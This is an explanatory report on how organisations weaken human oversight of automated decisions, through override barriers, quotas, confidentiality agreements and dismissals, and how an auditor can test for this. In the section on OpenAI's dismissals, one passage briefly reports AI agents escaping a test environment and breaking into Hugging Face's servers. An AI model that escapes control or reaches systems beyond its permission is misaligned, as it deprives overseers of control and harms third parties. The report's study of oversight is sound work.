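Overriding an AI system is harder when staff need a supervisor's approval than when they only have to choose an option from a drop-down menu. To get approval, they have to persuade the supervisor, who then shares the responsibility if the decision goes wrong.

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide whether the county should investigate reports of possible child abuse or neglect. Since 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chance that the county will remove the child from home within two years. If the score is above a certain threshold, the tool marks the call for mandatory investigation, and a screener who disagrees needs a supervisor's approval to close the case.

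For a time, a technical fault caused the tool to show some incorrect scores, which made it possible to study how staff used their power to override it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the correct scores and compared them with what staff had done. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when the score it showed misstated the risk, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. They had other information, including what the caller said, and could apparently tell that some scores were wrong.

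Screeners overrode the tool even though they needed approval to do so. But the researchers had no comparable group who could override without approval, so they couldn't say how many more mistakes staff would have corrected under a looser rule. In interviews for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami and colleagues found that organisational pressures and incentives also influenced how far Allegheny's workers relied on the tool. The interviews are evidence that workers felt some pressure, but they don't measure how much it changed their decisions.

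Staff discretion also affected racial disparities. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) estimated that the gap between the shares of Black and white children the county investigated would have been about 20 percentage points if it had followed the tool alone. With staff making the decisions, the gap was 9 points. This doesn't prove that each override was right, but a stricter sign-off rule could have widened the gap by making staff follow the scores more often.

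Supervisors' checks can also pressure staff to favour one decision. The Home Office's Electronic Monitoring Review Tool recommended whether a person on immigration bail should keep a GPS ankle tag or move to a handheld tracking device. According to Privacy International's account of the training materials, quality checkers only sent feedback if a caseworker kept someone on a tag, but could return the case for the caseworker to change if they had approved a move to the handheld device. The tool never recommended ending monitoring altogether, and the forms it generated had no template for that decision.

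Between May and August 2023, the Home Office used the tool in all 1,768 of its quarterly reviews. Privacy International reports that monitoring ended in only 0.9% of cases, which would be about 16 people. Few others may have qualified to have their monitoring ended, so it's unclear from this figure how much the missing option or the one-sided checks contributed to the low rate. The Home Office says it abandoned the tool in August 2023, but a letter from May 2024 refers to a recommendation from an automated support tool.

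### Performance targets

Managers can discourage overrides without controlling each one by judging staff on how closely their results match the software's predictions. Gaube and colleagues warn of a similar problem with productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly.

The best-documented case is naviHealth, a company owned by the US insurer UnitedHealth. It managed post-hospital care for people in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the government health insurance for older Americans. Its software, nH Predict, estimated how long a patient would need in a nursing home or rehabilitation unit. In November 2023, Ross and Herman of the news site STAT reported, based on internal documents and interviews, that managers wanted staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length. One former case manager said the company had dismissed her for missing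 its targets.

For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If managers applied the target to the average across a caseload, staff would have had slightly more flexibility. Suppose a case manager has ten patients with predicted stays of 20 days each, and one needs ten extra days. The total rises from 200 days to 210 when the limit is 202, so she has to cut eight days from the other nine patients' stays. She still has the authority to argue for a longer stay, but each time she does, her target becomes harder to meet.

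UnitedHealth said that it used nH Predict as a guide to the care a patient might need, not to decide coverage, and that coverage decisions followed Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. The company's physicians, not its case managers, made the formal decisions to refuse care, but those physicians would have relied partly on what case managers told them.

In October 2024 the majority staff of a US Senate subcommittee published *Refusal of Recovery*, a report on how Medicare Advantage insurers handled requests for this kind of care. UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance business, had refused 10.9% of requests in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. These figures can't show how often the reported target stopped an employee from supporting a longer stay, because they cover requests to start care and the target concerned how long patients stayed once they were receiving it. The report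 recommended that regulators make sure predictive technology does not unduly influence human reviewers.

Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, alleging that it used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement and disciplined staff who departed from the predictions. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of their claims but let two proceed, for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith. Those two claims rest on the company's promise, in its plan documents, that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The ruling did not decide whether the allegations were true. If the case produces internal records, comparing case managers' requests before and after a change in the target would provide better evidence than anything now public.

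### Fear of blame

Newspapers may name a bail judge if a defendant she releases commits a violent crime, but few people will notice if she jails someone who would have caused no trouble. A recommendation to release gives her some protection, because she can say afterwards that she followed official advice.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2023) uses a change in Kentucky law to measure how much recommendations matter. The state's risk assessment sorted defendants into low, moderate and high risk using a points score. From June 2011, judges received a recommendation to release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money bail, but no such recommendation for high-risk defendants. Albright compared defendants whose scores fell just below and just above the line between moderate and high risk, before and after the change. The two groups posed almost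 the same risk, but only the lower-scoring group gained a lenient recommendation. Anything else that affected both groups equally, such as a general shift towards leniency, should cancel out.

The recommendation increased lenient bail decisions in these borderline cases by about 40% in relative terms. For example, if judges would otherwise have released 30 of every 100 such defendants without money bail, they would release 42 with the recommendation.

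Albright argues that the recommendation gave judges reputational cover, so a visible mistake would harm them less. The study measures the change in decisions well, but this explanation is an interpretation. Judges may also have taken the recommendation as a statement of what lawmakers wanted. Judges who departed from it also had to give a reason, though a few words were enough, so some of the effect could have come from paperwork. The change may not last, either. Stevenson (2018) found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* that the law's effects in Kentucky faded as judges returned to their old habits.

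If reputational cover is the right explanation, a harsh recommendation should discourage leniency, because a judge who released someone against official advice would be more open to blame if things went wrong. Albright's main comparison can't confirm this, since judges in Kentucky received no recommendation for high-risk defendants. The possibility is still worrying for a hospital or welfare agency where the software mostly recommends refusal.

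People who have little choice may also feel less responsible for the result. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment on human oversight in which participants faced a drone crash. Those without a meaningful choice felt that they knew less and saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash. If an organisation makes overrides difficult, its staff might therefore feel that the system's mistakes have nothing to do with them.

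### The case for making overrides harder

Removing every barrier would also cause harm, because people override good advice as well as bad. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist who oversees a university admissions system and marks down applicants of colour whom it has ranked highly. In an earlier paper on Kentucky, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Albright found a less blatant disparity in real decisions. Judges were more likely to depart from the lenient recommendation for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white defendants. Requiring judges to give reasons could help them notice when they have none, and could help reviewers spot patterns across many cases.

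Records of overrides can also improve the software. According to its manuals, the Home Office collects reasons for overrides in IPIC to help identify problems in the tool's rules and data. Herrmann recommends that employees record why they intervened, since frequent corrections of the same kind suggest the system needs a permanent change. But the evaluation of the IPIC pilot found that staff chose "not listed" disproportionately often, so the Home Office was learning little from the extra work they did to give a reason.

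There is some experimental evidence that accountability makes people more careful. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave participants a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Participants made fewer over-reliance errors when they expected to have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. They had to answer for following the aid as well as for ignoring it. A rule that demands reasons only for overrides might have the opposite effect. Sterz and colleagues suggest that staff who must file a report to override an output may let it stand despite their doubts if they fear they couldn't explain themselves well. This is reasonable, but they did not measure how often it happens.

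How hard it should be to override the system also depends on which mistake is worse. Allegheny's rule makes it harder for one tired screener to dismiss a call about a child in serious danger, and many people would accept some unnecessary investigations in return. Extra work is harder to justify for an official who wants to stop a removal she thinks is wrong. An organisation could require a second opinion for overrides that expose someone to greater harm, and let staff make the others immediately.

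An office could also ask for reasons in a way that doesn't favour either accepting or rejecting the AI's recommendations. Suppose a caseworker handles 100 recommendations a day and rejects ten, and each explanation takes two minutes. Explaining only the rejections takes 20 minutes, which she can avoid by accepting everything. Explaining every decision would take more than three hours. If the computer picked 20 cases at random for her to explain, before she had decided any of them, she would spend 40 minutes writing, and rejecting a recommendation would no longer add to her work. On average, though, the office would have reasons for only two of the ten rejections, so it would be slower to discover a fault in the software.

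## Do confidentiality rules and fear of dismissal keep staff silent?

An override corrects only one decision, so someone who thinks a whole system is unsafe has to tell a person who can act on it. At an AI company, that often means revealing something the company wants to keep secret. OpenAI used an exit agreement for years before outsiders learned of it, which shows that secrecy rules can silence people. It is much harder to say how many people now keep quiet because they fear dismissal.

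A useful warning about an AI system often contains information that the company has good reason to keep secret. A thief could misuse stolen model weights, a competitor could copy an unreleased training method, and attackers could exploit a security hole that hasn't been fixed. Suppose an engineer finds that her company's monitoring software misses one kind of dangerous behaviour. To convince a colleague on another team, a director or an outside auditor, she has to show how the monitor works and where it fails, which would also help an attacker. If she needs her manager's permission to share this, the person responsible for the launch date decides who hears the warning. If the rules are vague, she has to guess what she is allowed to share, and she risks punishment for a wrong guess even though most of the benefit of her warning would go to other people.

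### OpenAI's exit agreements

*Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case history by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, describes an agreement that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign until 2024. It barred them from ever criticising the company or revealing that the agreement existed. Employees who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance, refused and expected to lose equity that news outlets valued at $1.7 million to $2 million, about 85% of his family's net worth.

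Vox reported on OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements in May 2024. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity. OpenAI then dropped the non-disparagement terms from its standard agreement and released most former employees from theirs. Altman said he hadn't known about the equity provisions, though Vox reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had approved them.

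By one estimate, more than 500 people may have signed the agreements. Many may have had no safety complaints, so the estimate doesn't show how many warnings the agreements suppressed. But everyone who signed knew about the agreements, and the public learned of them only after someone refused to sign.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". It asked companies to create anonymous reporting processes, support open criticism, stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements and not retaliate against staff who share confidential information about risks. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who still leads a research team there, was the only current employee to sign by name. In July, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to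 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, that the company's agreements broke federal whistleblower law. The SEC has not announced any action.

### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI also brought in METR to investigate, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Balesni was also working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, so that people can follow a model's reasoning and notice when it plans something dangerous. Wang had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases.

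The news came out on 1 October, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures. A week later they published a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, in which they gave their side:

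- **The leak.** They say they did not leak information for a press article about a supposedly less monitorable design, and that the article damaged their own work. They don't know who did.
- **Contact with METR.** Korbak tried to follow company policy, they write, but the investigation was unprecedented and OpenAI was developing its internal rules as it went along.
- **Work with other companies.** Balesni coordinated with board members and senior executives, checked in with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing material.
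- **An executive's email.** Wang had access for recruiting, with permission, and had asked the IT department to remove it. When she opened a sensitive email by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

They also mention a rumour about a shared board-level memo, which they say nobody at OpenAI ever raised with them.

OpenAI replied the next day. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes its statement that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) reports that the company said the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had disclosed, and that it does not dismiss employees for raising concerns. OpenAI told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not publish the details.

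Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak says the company told him it dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR. He wrote that talking to METR was his job.

Both accounts could be true. OpenAI could have dismissed Korbak for breaking an information rule, not for any opinion he held, even if the information concerned safety and the recipient was an auditor the company had invited in. Whether that was fair depends on what the rule said at the time and whether he could have known that. An investigator would need the policies in force that summer, the messages, and records of what happened to employees who shared similar material for commercial reasons. No independent body appears to have examined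 any of this, and there have been no public findings.

The researchers also claim that the dismissals and the talk about them have made former colleagues afraid to speak. This could be true even if OpenAI was right to dismiss all three. Employees who hear that three colleagues lost their jobs over "sensitive information", but not what the three had shared, may avoid legitimate conversations as well as forbidden ones. The researchers asked the company to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, which would help whether or not the dismissals were justified.

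No one has measured this fear directly. The researchers had left by the time they described it, and they have an interest in how people judge their case. Before the dismissals, 394 OpenAI staff had signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", so staff could disagree in large numbers then. An auditor could compare how often staff filed written objections or contacted outside evaluators before and after 1 October. A fall would support the researchers' claim, unless the company had changed the procedures or moved people to other work.

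The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR. That has not happened. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR as one of four outside assessors.

#### Earlier disputes

Other dismissals have led to similar disagreements. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in 2024 for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner said the company told him he would have received only a warning if he had not written a memo about security, according to the commentary *OpenAI 8 the right to warn*. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount another case in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a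 product launch. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her dismissal had nothing to do with her objections.

Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, says he lost his job in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety concerns about Grok to the company's leaders. He sued in 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026).

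These cases don't establish how common retaliation is. Safety staff handle unusually sensitive material and talk to outsiders as part of their work, so they would probably have more confidentiality disputes than other staff even at a company that never retaliated. For the same reason, a company that does retaliate can easily use a confidentiality rule as a pretext.

### What the law protects

Whistleblower law limits what an employer can do to someone who reports a problem, but only if the law covers that person, the problem and the recipient of the report. California's general law protects employees who report violations of the law to a government agency or within the company. Its main gap, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, is that it doesn't cover serious dangers that break no existing law. Many of the risks that worry AI researchers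 are of this kind.

#### California's SB 53

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, partly closes the gap for frontier developers, defined by the computing power they use in training. It protects "covered employees", whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act's transparency rules. They need reasonable cause to believe what they report.

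Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. This part of the law would not protect an employee who feared that a chatbot was harming teenagers one at a time, however many it harmed. To be protected, she would have to show reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking some other law.

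Under the rules on reporting and retaliation reproduced by FindLaw, a covered employee may report a problem to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct it. If she sues and shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. A court deciding whether to grant a temporary order must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues.

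Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must send monthly updates to whoever made a report. At least once a quarter, they must share reports and responses with officers and directors, except that a report is not shared with anyone it accuses. This lets the board hear bad news that managers might otherwise soften.

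California's SB 53 does not cover contractors or outside evaluators, and it does not explicitly protect anyone who goes public, even when danger is imminent, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. An earlier version covered contractors, but legislators removed them, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that critics objected to late amendments that narrowed who qualifies. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for each act of retaliation. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in that much in about ten minutes, though a lawsuit by the employee could cost it much more.

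SB 53 would probably not have settled the OpenAI dispute either. Its list of people an employee may tell does not include outside evaluators such as METR, so an employee who warned one candidly would have to rely on the company's permission. This is a serious gap if auditors are to learn what staff really think.

#### The EU and US federal proposals

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive covers more people, including contractors, former employees and job applicants. It also protects relatives who could suffer retaliation at work. The Institute for Law & AI considers this important in the San Francisco area, where both spouses often work in AI. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the directive to reports of breaches of the Act. People can report within the company or directly to the authorities. They can go public if an official report brings no appropriate action in time, if they reasonably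 believe the danger to the public is imminent, or if reporting to the authorities would probably lead to retaliation or achieve nothing.

The EU rules still apply only to breaches of law, but the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so failing to do so could itself be a breach. A bigger problem for staff in California is that they can send a report to the European Commission's AI Office, but might not be able to use European employment protections if they are dismissed in the United States.

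The United States has no general federal whistleblower law for private companies. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues, one of whom founded AIWI, consider Grassley's bill the strongest proposal. It would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the danger involved no violation of law and did not meet a threshold of 50 casualties. A third proposal, the draft Great American AI Act, also contains whistleblower protections. None of the three was law when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August.

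| Law | Who can report | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general law | Employees | Violations of law | Government agencies, managers, colleagues who can investigate |
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Danger from catastrophic risk; breaches of SB 53's transparency rules | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, covered colleagues who can investigate |
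| EU directive, with the AI Act | Employees, contractors, former staff, applicants | Breaches of the AI Act | The company or authorities; the public in limited cases |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Employees; also contractors in the defence-bill version | Violations of law; substantial and specific dangers | The company or the government |

The Institute for Law & AI warns that companies can neutralise a whistleblower statute through the agreements they require employees to sign. Grassley's bill would stop employers from forcing whistleblower disputes into private arbitration, where the public would learn little about them.

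### What companies promise their staff

Few AI developers publish their whistleblowing policies. In July 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI, 2025) named Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral as companies that had not. The Information reported that one company, which it did not name, answered AIWI's campaign for publication with a cease-and-desist letter. In the Future of Life Institute's November 2025 survey of companies, *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), xAI and Anthropic said they had non-public policies, and the Chinese developer Z.ai declined to answer. In January 2026 AIWI's case history still listed OpenAI as the only major developer with a fully published policy.

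The institute also scores companies out of ten on whether they have said clearly that confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements can't prevent staff from reporting safety concerns. AIWI gives the scores as of January:

| Company | Full policy published | Score on agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No, but promised | 10 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 7 |
| Google | No | 7 |
| Meta | No | 0 |
| xAI | No | 0 |
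| Z.ai | No | 0 |

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, published in October 2024 and expanded in January 2026, forbids retaliation and states that employees may report to government agencies. Staff can also use an anonymous hotline, which OpenAI opened in April 2024. AIWI's preliminary review found that the promise not to retaliate may not be legally binding, and that investigators are not clearly separate from the legal department, human resources and executives. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* similarly objects that reports go through the lawyers who would defend the company if the employee sued.

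Anthropic has the best score for its public statement about agreements, but outsiders haven't seen the rest of its policy and so can't check it. OpenAI's policy is open to inspection, but most of the disputes described above arose at OpenAI.

### How often does fear keep people silent?

Nobody appears to have published a reliable estimate of how many AI company employees have withheld a safety concern. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* reports interviews in which many current and former insiders did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. People who agree to such interviews may be unusually worried, so the findings can't show how common these problems are. AIWI has since worked with Coventry University to develop a survey of AI company staff, but it plans to use the results for internal strategy and research, not to compare companies.

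Some staff do criticise AI companies publicly. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence, and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*). Coxon, however, was already leaving the company.

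Research in other workplaces suggests that silence is common and that fear is only one cause. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees in various industries, and 85% recalled at least one occasion when they felt unable to raise an important concern with a superior. They worried about being seen as troublemakers and damaging relationships, which are concerns that can arise without any threat from an employer, and many thought that speaking up would achieve nothing.

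Retaliation also happens often enough to make fear reasonable. In a 2010 US Merit Systems Protection Board survey of federal employees, about a third of those who believed they had been identified as the source of a report said they had experienced threats or reprisals. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied alleged frauds at 216 large US companies. Of the employees who had exposed a fraud and been publicly named, 82% said they had been dismissed, quit under pressure or lost responsibilities. The first figure relies on people's own perceptions and the second comes from major scandals, so neither measures the risk to an engineer who raises a doubt at a meeting.

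Fear may also affect what people say they would do more than what they actually do. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005) combined 26 samples totalling 18,781 people and found that personal and workplace factors predicted intentions to blow the whistle better than they predicted actual whistleblowing. A survey asking AI staff whether they would report a danger could therefore lead an auditor to overestimate or underestimate how many would do so. In the federal survey, employees gave more weight to whether their agency would act on a report than to fear of its reaction. Colleen Taylor, the Robodebt compliance officer, had given up hope that reporting would lead to action by the time she retired. Staff may therefore learn to keep quiet even at a company that fully protects them, if it never acts on their reports.

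### When nobody reports anything

If a reporting channel receives no reports, staff may have no concerns or may be afraid to use it. Suppose staff at one company have two serious concerns a year and a 25% chance of reporting each one. Staff at another have 25 serious concerns a year but only a 2% chance of reporting each one. If each decision to report is independent, the first company will receive no reports in 56% of years and the second in 60%. An auditor can therefore hardly tell the two companies apart from a year without reports alone.

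Company size helps somewhat in interpreting the number of reports. NAVEX, which runs reporting systems for employers, finds a median of around 1.5 reports a year for every 100 employees. At that rate, a company with 2,000 staff would receive about 30 a year, and receiving none would suggest that staff don't know about the channel, don't trust it or raise their concerns elsewhere. But most reports concern matters like harassment and expenses, so a busy hotline could still receive none of the staff's concerns about AI.

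Stubben and Welch (2020) studied internal reporting at US public companies and found that those with more reports tended to face fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines. A large number of reports therefore does not mean that a company is badly run. Employees may report more where managers listen, and early reports may let managers fix problems before they become expensive.

An auditor needs to know how many concerns staff had. If anonymous surveys, exit interviews or incident records reveal ten serious worries in a year and none reached the reporting channel, staff are avoiding it. They may have good reasons, such as having told a manager who fixed the problem the same day. Anonymity may also offer little protection when only a few people could have known about a fault. If six engineers saw a test result, a report about it narrows the source to those six. The Institute for Law & AI notes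 that SB 53 does not explicitly forbid a company from trying to find out which of them reported it.

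## How does an auditor test for these problems?

Suppose a welfare agency uses software to recommend whether to suspend people's benefits. A caseworker sees each recommendation and can accept or override it, and the agency tells the public that a person makes every decision. To test this claim, an auditor has to learn who can change or stop the software, what caseworkers do with its recommendations, and what consequences they face for disagreeing.

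The auditor works through seven steps in order, because each step turns up things to check in the next. Interviews, for instance, go better once the auditor has read some files and can ask about particular cases.

### Set the scope and criteria

The scope defines which system, decisions, period and staff the audit covers. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three layers of oversight, which help the auditor decide whose work to include. At this agency, caseworkers would correct single recommendations, analysts would look for patterns across thousands of them and redesign the software if necessary, and compliance officers would enforce the law and the supplier's contract. An auditor who looked only at the caseworkers might find that they worked diligently but miss that nobody had read their corrections for a year.

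Criteria have to be specific enough for the agency to fail them, and "human oversight is meaningful" is too vague. A better starting point is to test whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and organisational protection they need, as Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) propose in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*. The test is meant to detect what they call "fictional human oversight", in which a person officially supervises the system but lacks the practical capacity to exercise independent judgement.

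Two regulators have published questions that help turn those conditions into tests. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from March, lists several dozen questions. The authority issued a final version in July after hearing from companies and experts, according to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025). The European Data Protection Supervisor, which regulates the EU's own institutions, followed with a self-assessment list, *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026).

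| What the caseworker needs | Question to ask | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Could she make the decision without the software? | Her decisions on test cases that show no recommendation |
| Time | How many decisions must she make each day? | Quotas, computer logs, timed walk-throughs |
| Evidence | Can she see facts the software doesn't use? | Her screen, and logs of the documents she opens |
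| Authority | When she overrides, does the outcome change? | Overrides traced through to the payment |
| Protection | What happens to her afterwards? | Appraisals, pay and disciplinary records |

None of these documents sets a general pass mark, so the auditor should choose one before anybody sees the results. Otherwise the agency can argue afterwards that catching half the errors was the expected standard. Kasneci and Kasneci's paper is a perspective piece without new data, and it doesn't show that organisations meeting the five conditions make fewer harmful mistakes.

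This step doesn't show what happens in practice, and it can hide a problem if the organisation keeps its worst system out of scope. The auditor should list whatever the organisation asked to leave out. The Dutch authority also warns of tunnel vision, because a long list of questions about human review can distract from a decision that would be unethical even with careful review.

### Draw the approval chain as written and as practised

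The auditor works out the written approval chain from policies, committee rules, supplier contracts and the list of computer accounts that can alter the system. The auditor then works out the chain used in practice by tracing real events, such as the launch, the last five changes and the last pause, through emails, change logs and minutes to the people who made each decision.

At the welfare agency, a committee might have to approve any change to the risk score at which the software recommends suspension. If the change log shows that the supplier lowered that score on two Sundays, and neither change appears in the committee's minutes, the supplier holds a power that the agency thinks it gave to the committee. People can also appear in the approval chain without taking part. A legal adviser who approved all five changes within a minute of receiving them probably didn't read them.

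Comparing the two drawings shows where practice departs from the rules. The comparison relies mostly on evidence that people created before they expected an audit, but it misses whatever they settled by phone. Routine changes also show little about who would take charge in an emergency, which is one reason to rehearse stopping the system later.

### Reconstruct a sample of past decisions

The auditor next takes individual decisions and reconstructs what the software displayed, which documents the caseworker opened, how long she had the file open, what she decided and what happened to the claimant. The auditor should choose the files, because the agency would be tempted to offer its tidiest ones.

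The EDPS suggests a fixed sampling rate, such as 10% of the decision logs, and a mix of outcomes. For a large system, the number of files matters more than the percentage. If 2% of decisions have a serious flaw, a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of missing them all. The chance falls to 13% with 100 files and about 2% with 200. Adding every complaint, override and successful appeal will turn up more problems, but the auditor has to count those files separately because they are not typical.

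To reconstruct a decision well, an auditor needs records of what people saw at the time. For *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) had the scores that Allegheny County's screeners saw, but could not recreate the technical fault for calls from before the tool's launch. Some facts had also changed since the calls, such as which adult the county regarded as the perpetrator. An auditor who judges a decision by the current file may blame a caseworker for ignoring something she couldn't have known.

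An auditor can use logs to prove that something didn't happen. For example, if the logs show that a caseworker never opened the claimant's reply, the caseworker can't have weighed it. Logs are much weaker evidence that someone paid attention, since a file may stay open for ten minutes while its reader is on the phone. Auditors also can't reconstruct what happened if nobody kept a record, as with the search keywords in Barcelona.

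### Interview staff at several levels

The auditor should talk separately to caseworkers, supervisors, managers, executives and former staff. Differences between their accounts are often more useful than any one answer. For example, a manager may believe that an override takes one minute, while a caseworker can show that it takes twelve. To estimate how long people need, the Dutch Data Protection Authority recommends walking through the process several times with those who do the work, using synthetic data if necessary.

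The authority's questions cover how easily staff can go against the algorithm, whether they suffer for it and whether they feel free to criticise the process around it. If an auditor asks these questions in general terms, staff may give the official answer. It is better to begin by asking them when they last thought the software was wrong and what they did.

Public employment offices in Poland used an algorithm to profile unemployed people. Staff could correct its results, but according to their handbook, the system recorded every change. An adviser told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zielenska (2022) that a trainer had warned staff not to correct profiles, because the ministry would check and they would "have to explain themselves". Staff rarely went against the algorithm. An auditor who tested only the software would have found that the correction function worked, but would not have heard about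 the trainer's warning.

Staff won't say much if their managers can work out who said what. The auditor can interview more people than necessary so that nobody stands out, keep the notes away from the organisation, and omit from the report any detail that only one person could have known. The auditor should also tell staff at the start that a court might order the release of the notes, since a promise of complete secrecy could prove false.

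Interviews are a poor way to measure how common a problem is. If 20 of the agency's 200 caseworkers volunteer and 12 describe being punished for overriding the system, that is 60% of the volunteers, but the share of all caseworkers could be anywhere from 6% to 96% because the other 180 were not interviewed. Choosing interviewees at random helps, though frightened people may still decline or give safe answers. Interviews are most useful for finding leads. If several people name the same supervisor, the auditor can read that supervisor's records next.

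### Compare what people are told with what they are paid and promoted for

Organisations usually tell staff to question the software. The auditor can compare that message with quotas, bonus formulas, promotion decisions and disciplinary cases, and check whether someone in each role would be worse off for intervening correctly.

An auditor can often test for these problems with arithmetic. If accepting a recommendation takes eight minutes, a caseworker with 400 working minutes a day can complete 50 files by accepting every recommendation. If an override takes an extra 20 minutes, each one reduces her total by two and a half files, so a single override puts her below a daily quota of 48.

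An auditor can compare behaviour before and after a change in incentives, such as a new quota or bonus. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail judges facing competitive elections. Just before the vote, these judges were much more likely to follow the algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to normal soon afterwards, and how often released defendants missed court or were rearrested changed little. As this case illustrates, a change in how often people override an algorithm shows that pressure affects their decisions, but not that it makes those decisions better or worse.

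The auditor should also check what happened to people who overrode the system or objected to it, for example by comparing their ratings, pay, shifts and promotions over the next two years with those of colleagues who had similar jobs and similar earlier ratings. Small numbers make this difficult. If four frequent overriders all missed promotion, the cause may be retaliation, or it may be carelessness that also explains their overrides. Reading the overrides can help the auditor tell which is more likely. Personnel files also won't show informal penalties, such as a supervisor who stops answering someone's questions.

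### Rehearse a stop and time it

The EDPS checklist includes a formal mechanism that lets operators halt an entire system when they suspect a systemic fault, without risk of reprisal. An auditor can run a drill to check whether the people on duty can halt the system, because a written policy alone doesn't establish that.

In a drill, the auditor gives a caseworker realistic signs of a fault, perhaps a run of suspensions for people with the same surname, and starts a clock. Every stage needs its own time:

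| Stage | Time in an invented drill |
|---|---|
| The caseworker recognises a pattern | 20 minutes |
| She reaches someone with authority to stop the system | 3 hours |
| That person decides | 30 minutes |
| A technician switches the system off | 10 minutes |
| Total | 4 hours |

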